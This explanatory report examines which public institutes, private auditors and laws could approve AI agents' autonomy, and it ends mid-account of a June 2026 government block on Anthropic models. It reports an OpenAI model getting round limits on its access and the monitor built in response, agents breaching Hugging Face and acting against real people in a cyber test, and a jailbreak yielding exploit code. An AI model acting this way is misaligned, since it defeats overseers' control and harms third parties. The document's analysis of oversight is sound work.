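# Government safety institutes and private audit firms as approvers of AI autonomy

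## What does approving an AI system's autonomy involve, and who could do it?

Approving an AI system's autonomy means deciding that it may act with less human checking, for longer, or with wider access than before. This has become a practical question because of AI agents, which consist of an AI model and software called a harness. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the harness connects the model to files, accounts and software tools and determines which actions it can take. This allows an agent to change a setting or install a program, whereas a chatbot only answers.

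AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much autonomy their agents get. The main outside candidates for a role in these decisions are public institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, and private auditors, which are non-government organisations that assess AI companies or their systems. An approver is a body whose consent is required before a system gets more autonomy. No public institute or private auditor appears to have that power today.

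A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, might use an agent to find faults in the software of its online service and write repairs, which an engineer reads before installing. The company might then want the agent to install its own repairs on the live service for several days at a stretch, with no engineer signing off. Companies already use agents for similar work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, lists deploying fixes to live web applications among the higher-risk uses, though Claude, which did the scoring, gave it only 3.6 out of 10 for risk.

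### What the company would loosen

An approver first has to consider how long the agent works unchecked, because hundreds of later repairs can be made on top of a bad one from the first day before anyone looks. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked between starting and stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one interval in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Several days is far outside that range, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) already describes models that may act autonomously for hours, days or even weeks.

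The company would also give the agent access to more tools and accounts. An agent that writes repairs needs to read the code, while one that installs them needs credentials for the live service and perhaps for the customer database behind it. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, cites wiping a live database as an example of the accidents agents can cause. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call an agent's reach "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy. By their definitions, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The distinction is useful to designers, but an approver has to consider both together, since several unwatched days with read-only access are much less risky than several with the database password.

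An approver also has to consider consent, meaning which actions need a person's approval first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, covers which actions need explicit approval, whether one approval extends to everything that follows, and whether the user can withdraw it. Requiring consent at every step is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people tire of clicking. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and intervening. The company in the example could do the same, provided somebody is actually watching. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that designers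 choose whether a person must approve an action, but no consent rule changes whether the action can be undone. Engineers can usually roll back a faulty repair, but they cannot restore lost customer records that have no backup.

A company can loosen all three without changing the model. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise treats "allowed autonomy" as a permission separate from skill. Usage data fit this view. The longest Claude Code runs grew gradually longer, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

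### Four tasks

To properly approve a company's AI agent to act autonomously, someone has to set a standard, test the agent against it, decide whether to approve it, and enforce the decision.

The standard would state how many faulty repairs are tolerable, how quickly an engineer must be able to reverse one, and what the agent may never touch. The terms for levels of autonomy are unsettled. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A3 carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, an A3 agent is still supervised, and the freedom the company wants begins at A4. Krywko also reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

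Testing would mean running the agent for days in a copy of the live service, with planted faults. Feng and colleagues sketch one method, called assisted evaluation. The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent falls short, a person gives it simple approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice in the round after that, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. The method shows how much help an agent needs to succeed but little about the damage it does when it fails, which is what matters in the example.

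Whoever decides then weighs the results and may attach conditions to an approval, such as a four-day limit and no access to the customer database. A false approval lets an unsafe agent work on the service unchecked, while a false refusal keeps engineers checking repairs that a safe agent would have got right.

After an agent is approved, someone has to confirm that the company keeps to the conditions, cut off the agent's credentials if it breaks them, and notice when the approval is out of date. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", documents that cap the level at which an agent may operate and that the developer would have to renew whenever the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

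One body need not do all of this. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and split each audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, with no separate step for enforcement. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues observed that the state does more of the work where risks are uncertain, information is sensitive, checking is expensive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They did not measure which arrangement worked better.

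The company's request could likewise involve more than one body. An audit firm might run the agent in the copied service and pass the results to a public institute, which decides. Or the institute might do the testing and leave the decision to a regulator with power over the company. Brundage and colleagues favour having private auditors do the evaluation, while public authorities set minimum requirements and penalise negligent audits, as in financial auditing. In Feng and colleagues' certificate scheme, by contrast, the same body runs the tests and issues the certificate.

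### Releasing a model is a different decision

Most government testing so far has concerned the release of models to people outside the company that developed them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. In setting out its approach, the AI Safety Institute defined evaluations as assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system. Such evaluations tell an approver what a model can do, but the approver in the example needs to know what an agent will do over several days, with those credentials, in that service. In *Safety first?*, a May 2024 critique, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked UK AISI for something closer to this, namely evaluations of systems in their context of use, carried out with the regulators of each sector.

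UK AISI has not claimed to approve releases either. techUK (2024), a technology trade association, explained that the institute is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their models. In a review of its first year, the institute wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. In October 2024 it called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. Certifying an agent for days of unsupervised work would have been even harder than certifying a model for release, because the tester must also account for the tools, the setting and the passage of time.

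The timing differs too. A company releases a model once, but it can give an agent more freedom at any time, including in-house before release. In the example, the model may have been on sale for months, and it does not change when the engineer stops signing off. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessment at the end of 2025 was voluntary and consisted of one-off snapshots, mostly of models, so a change like this would normally get no outside check. Customers make such changes as well. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyners not builders* notes that when a customer runs the agent, the customer is responsible for its behaviour.

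### The developer decides today

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused access to a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. It had allowed limited internal use under monitoring, but the model often kept trying when it met obstacles that had stopped earlier models, and at times it got round technical limits on what it could reach. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

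OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access, and several weeks after doing so, it reported no serious circumvention.

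OpenAI does not name any outside body whose agreement was required. It chose the standard, ran the tests, made the decision and kept the power to pause. It also does not give a catch rate or a threshold that the replay had to meet, so an outsider cannot tell how close the decision was. However, the company found the problem itself and stopped using a useful tool until it had a remedy.

In this episode, OpenAI found that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. An approver who inspected the example agent's repairs one by one could miss this, as could one who only tested the agent beforehand.

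A White House official defended leaving such decisions with the companies, telling Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that they have the most expertise and that "These people are not 12-year-olds." Brundage and colleagues reply that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, in part because members of close-knit teams suppress their doubts. They add that developers judge whether a system is too risky while competing on capability, speed and market position, and that safety staff come under pressure to sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety problems which developers then fixed. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have a stake in what they recommend. The conflict of interest they describe is still real, and it is present in the example,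 where the company saves engineers' time from the first day while customers bear much of the loss if the agent corrupts their records.

By late 2026 this doubt had spread well beyond researchers. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that voluntary disclosure depends on companies' goodwill, which he does not think is enough. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Soon afterwards the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts who can check that developers are managing the risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

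### The candidates

Feng and colleagues suggest three kinds of issuer for their certificates: a government agency, a for-profit company or a non-profit organisation.

Public institutes answer, at least formally, to elected governments. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented UK AISI as a state-backed organisation working for the public interest, on the view that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models but cannot impose decisions on companies, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. CAISI sits in the US Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and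 Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is more familiar from its published testing. Testing agents is itself hazardous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts an incident in which agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, and had resumed most of its evaluations by October.

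Commercial audit firms assess companies for a fee. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities, which the company in the example would badly need to know. Brundage and colleagues see an advantage for the private sector in general, because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to match the pace of development. The obvious worry is client dependence, where an auditor relies on the company it audits for fees, access or future work. There is little public evidence of commercial firms judging how much freedom a frontier developer's agent should have.

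Non-profit evaluators fit neither type neatly. They have no shareholders and do not report to a minister, but they depend on developers for access. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, says that it takes no funding from frontier developers. It investigated the July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave under test. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements giving METR, Transluce, and the evaluators Apollo Research and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as its developers intend) and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI described the work as independent assessment and public reporting,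 not as a power to approve or refuse.

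## Who has the legal power to stop or permit an AI system now?

A body with the power to stop an AI system can order a company to restrict or withdraw one already in use. An approver would need a stronger power, the power to permit. By late 2026, no body in the EU, Britain or the United States had that power over AI systems in general. The European Commission's AI Office could order a company to take a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, off the EU market. The public institutes in Britain and the United States could test only what developers chose to show them. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices can block products in their own fields, including those that contain AI, but an agent that repairs an online service falls outside those fields.

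### UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so it has no legal powers of its own. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary arrangements that grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. A developer that refuses access breaks no law, and the institute cannot demand the model's code or the company's own test results, or order the company to delay a release.

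The institute can influence decisions by telling a developer what it found and by briefing ministers and the regulators who do have powers. But the company with the repair agent could let the institute run the agent in a copy of its service, read a damning result, and still stop requiring the engineer's sign-off the next morning. The UK's data protection regulator could order the company to stop handling customers' personal data unlawfully, which might force it to stop using the agent. That order would concern the data, not the agent's autonomy, and would probably come after a leak.

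Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. As Kyle described it, his plan would have secured the institute's access to models but would not have given it the power to block them.

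### CAISI

CAISI's legal basis is equally weak. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and no statute establishes it or defines its job. The department has renamed it twice without needing a vote in Congress, and a president could redirect or close it the same way. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director.

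CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. The early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, promised NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had reported more than 40 evaluations. Federal law does not require any developer to sign an agreement, wait for the results or act on them.

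The Associated Press compared CAISI's role with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national safety standards that carmakers must meet. CAISI does something like the crash test but has no equivalent of the rest. Some members of Congress want to change this. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers security testing of frontier models.

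### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts no duty on AI developers. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can put duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president the power to do so. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on such a power, the Defense Production Act of 1950, when it told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.

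Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for how good a model is at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. They would get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

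The order does not give the government the power to block a model's release. If the NSA found on day 29 that a model could break into power stations, the developer could still release it on day 31. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This provision limits how agencies may read that section but does not affect the government's other legal powers. In 2026, the administration used one of those powers, export controls, to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

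The review would also miss the repair agent in most cases. The agent's model might well meet the definition because it is skilled at finding software flaws, and an agent that can fix a flaw can often exploit it. But the 30 days end at release, and the company could loosen the agent's controls long after that.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps because major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may draw the definition narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also says that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Funding is another weak point because the order relies on existing budgets.

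Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict work for anyone but their government sponsor, so developers do not pay them. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal would add expertise and a second opinion to the classification of models, but developers could still release covered models.

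The contents of the finished framework are hard to judge from outside. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had completed it and would meet industry partners the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described it as a test of hacking capabilities, completed weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the document was still unpublished. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and attackers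 learn what to try. But because the White House has withheld the procedure as well as the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that took part was seriously examined.

The government has more leverage as a customer. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agencies must ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency that doubts an AI agent can decline to use it or have a person check each step, but this restricts only the government's own use.

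### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that binds companies directly in every member state. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

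The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The office can start by demanding documents. If those do not settle whether a provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. After that, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that withholds information, blocks an evaluation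 or ignores an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

The office may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A private auditor could therefore test a model using the office's legal right of access, while the Commission would still make the decision. UK AISI and CAISI cannot give an outside firm this authority because they do not have it themselves.

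Even so, the AI Office has no power to approve an AI system. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Act's rules for these providers also concern the model as a whole. A decision by the company in the example to let its agent work unwatched for four days would give the office a reason to step in only if the change was relevant to a systemic risk or to the provider's duties to manage one. A corrupted customer database at one firm would be unlikely to qualify.

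### The White House Accord

The most prominent mention of private auditors in US policy came in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported that month.

Under the companies' commitments, each company monitors the risks of its AI and sets up internal controls, and internal teams deal with the risks that come to light. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings and the response. Everyone in this process except the outside assessors is part of the company, and the company hires the assessors.

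Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but saw a large gap, because the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how an assessor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. The firm's objectivity is in doubt if it also helped design the controls. Customers may also take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks lay outside the scope.

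Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would favour it over newcomers and over non-profit evaluators without accreditation. Anyone can check her account of what the accord omits against its text, so that account does not depend on her firm's interest. Her proposed remedy deserves more caution, because accreditation shows that a firm follows a recognised procedure, and nobody has yet agreed on one for judging how far to trust an agent.

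One private product comes close to an audit firm's approval of AI autonomy. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC have paired SOC 2, a standard examination of a service company's controls, with a certification called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents and a retest every quarter. An agent can change between retests. A customer might refuse to buy an agent without the certificate, but the developer could still run that agent itself.

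When an assessor finds a serious problem, Desai leaves the next step to the developer, which must decide whether to test further, make repairs or restrict the release. The accord gives the assessor no way to compel any of these steps.

### Illinois

Illinois went further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. These developers are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's figure, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's frontier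 AI law requires independent audits.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. No state body licenses the auditor or approves the developer's choice.

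The audit tests compliance with the act's requirements, which centre on a safety framework that the developer writes. The framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the act limits to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two required topics concern autonomy. The developer must explain how it reviews its safety measures when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used in-house evades oversight. An auditor could therefore report that a company broke a promise to check an agent's safeguards before giving it wider use.

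However, the auditor measures the company against its own promises. A developer with a weak framework can pass, and one whose framework blocks a new use can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public embarrassment is the main restraint on such changes. The rules probably wouldn't cover the repair agent at all, because faulty repairs to one online service would rarely cause close to $1 billion in damage.

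If an auditor finds that a developer has materially departed from the act, the audit report must describe each departure, the reason for it and any recommended improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the unredacted version. The act does not require the developer to suspend a model or reverse a decision. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only if the company broke its own framework, skipped the audit or made misleading statements about its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those amounts are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

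From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the act gives the agency no safety test to apply to it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

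The act gives the state information that the federal government lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These reports could alert the state to a dangerous loosening of controls that no release would have revealed, but the state would need another law to give it the power to act.

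### California

California regulates AI auditors but lets developers ignore them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how organisations apply for the status, what qualifies them and how they lose it. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an AI auditor may be a company, a non-profit or an academic institution. The agency must consider its technical staff, its management of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but, as in Illinois, payment cannot depend on the result.

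The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or running an AI system, so a developer could ignore a bad report. It also disclaims any state endorsement of a system that an IVO has assessed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

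Earlier versions of the bill would have given private bodies far more influence by letting them certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. At first, a developer could have used a certificate as a defence if an injured person sued. A later version weakened this to a presumption, open to rebuttal, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Certificates would have been voluntary, but companies would have had a strong reason to seek them. Lawmakers dropped both ideas. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it, so a good audit gives the developer a modest legal benefit and a bad one may help the victim.

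According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the companion law requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, one that assesses the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, without registering. Registered auditors must give the client a signed and dated report, and may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would likely impair their judgment. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

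Lawmakers loosened one safeguard before passing the act. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final act mentions a ban only on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Unless the general rule on conflicts prevented it, an auditor could give a client a favourable report and take a job there as soon as the audit ended.

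AB 1405 therefore penalizes bad auditors but attaches no consequence for the developer to bad audit results. Starting with auditors makes some sense, because a state that later wanted to give them a veto would first need to know who they are and be able to remove the careless ones. Under this law, a Californian developer in 2029 will be able to choose among registered auditors or use none.

### Which body does which task

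The table compares these bodies on the four tasks of approval. It describes their legal position in November 2026, including duties that start later under the Illinois and California laws.

| Body | Sets the standard | Tests | Decides | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes, in its own safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, over its own systems |
| UK AISI | No binding standards | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
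| CAISI | Voluntary guidance only | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | A classified threshold for hacking skill | With other agencies, if the developer agrees | Only whether a model is "covered" | No |
| EU AI Office | Applies the duties in the AI Act | Yes, and can compel access | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but gives no prior approval | Yes, through Commission orders and fines |
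| Outside assessors under the White House Accord | Undefined | Yes, the developer's internal controls | No | No |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | No, they apply the act and the developer's framework | Yes, compliance once a year from 2028 | Opinion only | No, the attorney general can sue |
| California's IVOs | Propose their own methods when they apply to the state | Only if a company hires them | Opinion only | No |

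## How far do politics shape what a government institute can do?

Public institutes answer to elected governments, which is the main argument for preferring them to private auditors as approvers of AI autonomy. For the same reason, politicians can change what an institute does. They can choose and dismiss its leaders, set its budget, rewrite its mandate, control what it publishes and change whom it reports to. Between June 2025 and November 2026, American officials appear to have done all of this to CAISI except cut its budget, and Congress voted on none of it. In June 2026 the administration also forced two Anthropic models offline and delayed an OpenAI one. CAISI ran tests in both cases, but its results seem to have influenced the decisions to lift these restrictions more than the decisions to impose them.

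### What officials changed at CAISI

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its title. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he described this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". A year later he cited national security when he acted against Anthropic. The department also told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the body that tests American models now also defends their makers abroad.

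After the institute was renamed CAISI, it continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. At a hearing reported by MeriTalk in January 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write CAISI into law, said that it and its predecessor had "many of the same functions". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the same hearing that CAISI should focus on standards. That would make it less useful as an approver, because it would describe how to test an agent but leave the testing to others.

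In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI director after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce Department official as saying that the department decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his onboarding, and picked Chris Fall instead. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department has confirmed the replacement, but the reported motive comes from unnamed sources.

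The motive may have been concern about a conflict of interest, since the director would be judging a former employer's models. But Burns had given up his Anthropic equity, which is the usual remedy, and had moved across the country for the job. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, so a career at an AI company did not rule people out of senior posts. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and Burns's experience gives them a reason to turn down a government job.

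Fall resigned in July after three months. The department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated the appointment had been interim from the start, although in April the department had called him "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

CAISI stopped publishing in June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop issuing its model assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same sources said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman,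 Liz Huston, praised Cairncross in reply and did not address the instruction. The halt itself is well established. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why.

An institute that publishes its findings lets outsiders see when its government has ignored them. If CAISI judged a model unsafe and an official approved it anyway, only a published report would show that politics had overridden the testing. The case for keeping hacking tests secret does not extend to the general comparisons of models that CAISI had also published. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office also declined to produce key documents on the voluntary testing framework, after reaching an agreement in September with the Protect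 Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law.

The evidence for a change in reporting lines is weaker. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. If the account is right, the arrangement is hard to challenge because an informal request leaves no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

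The budget is the one route for political influence that runs mainly through Congress. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government computing. Both comparisons put UK AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million. The lower figure for CAISI is the better guide to what it can rely on, since the loan covers only two years.

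UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff. A bill before the House Science Committee, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the ceiling set by House appropriators. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

### The block on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Both were offline by the night of 12 June.

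The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, reported a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

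According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

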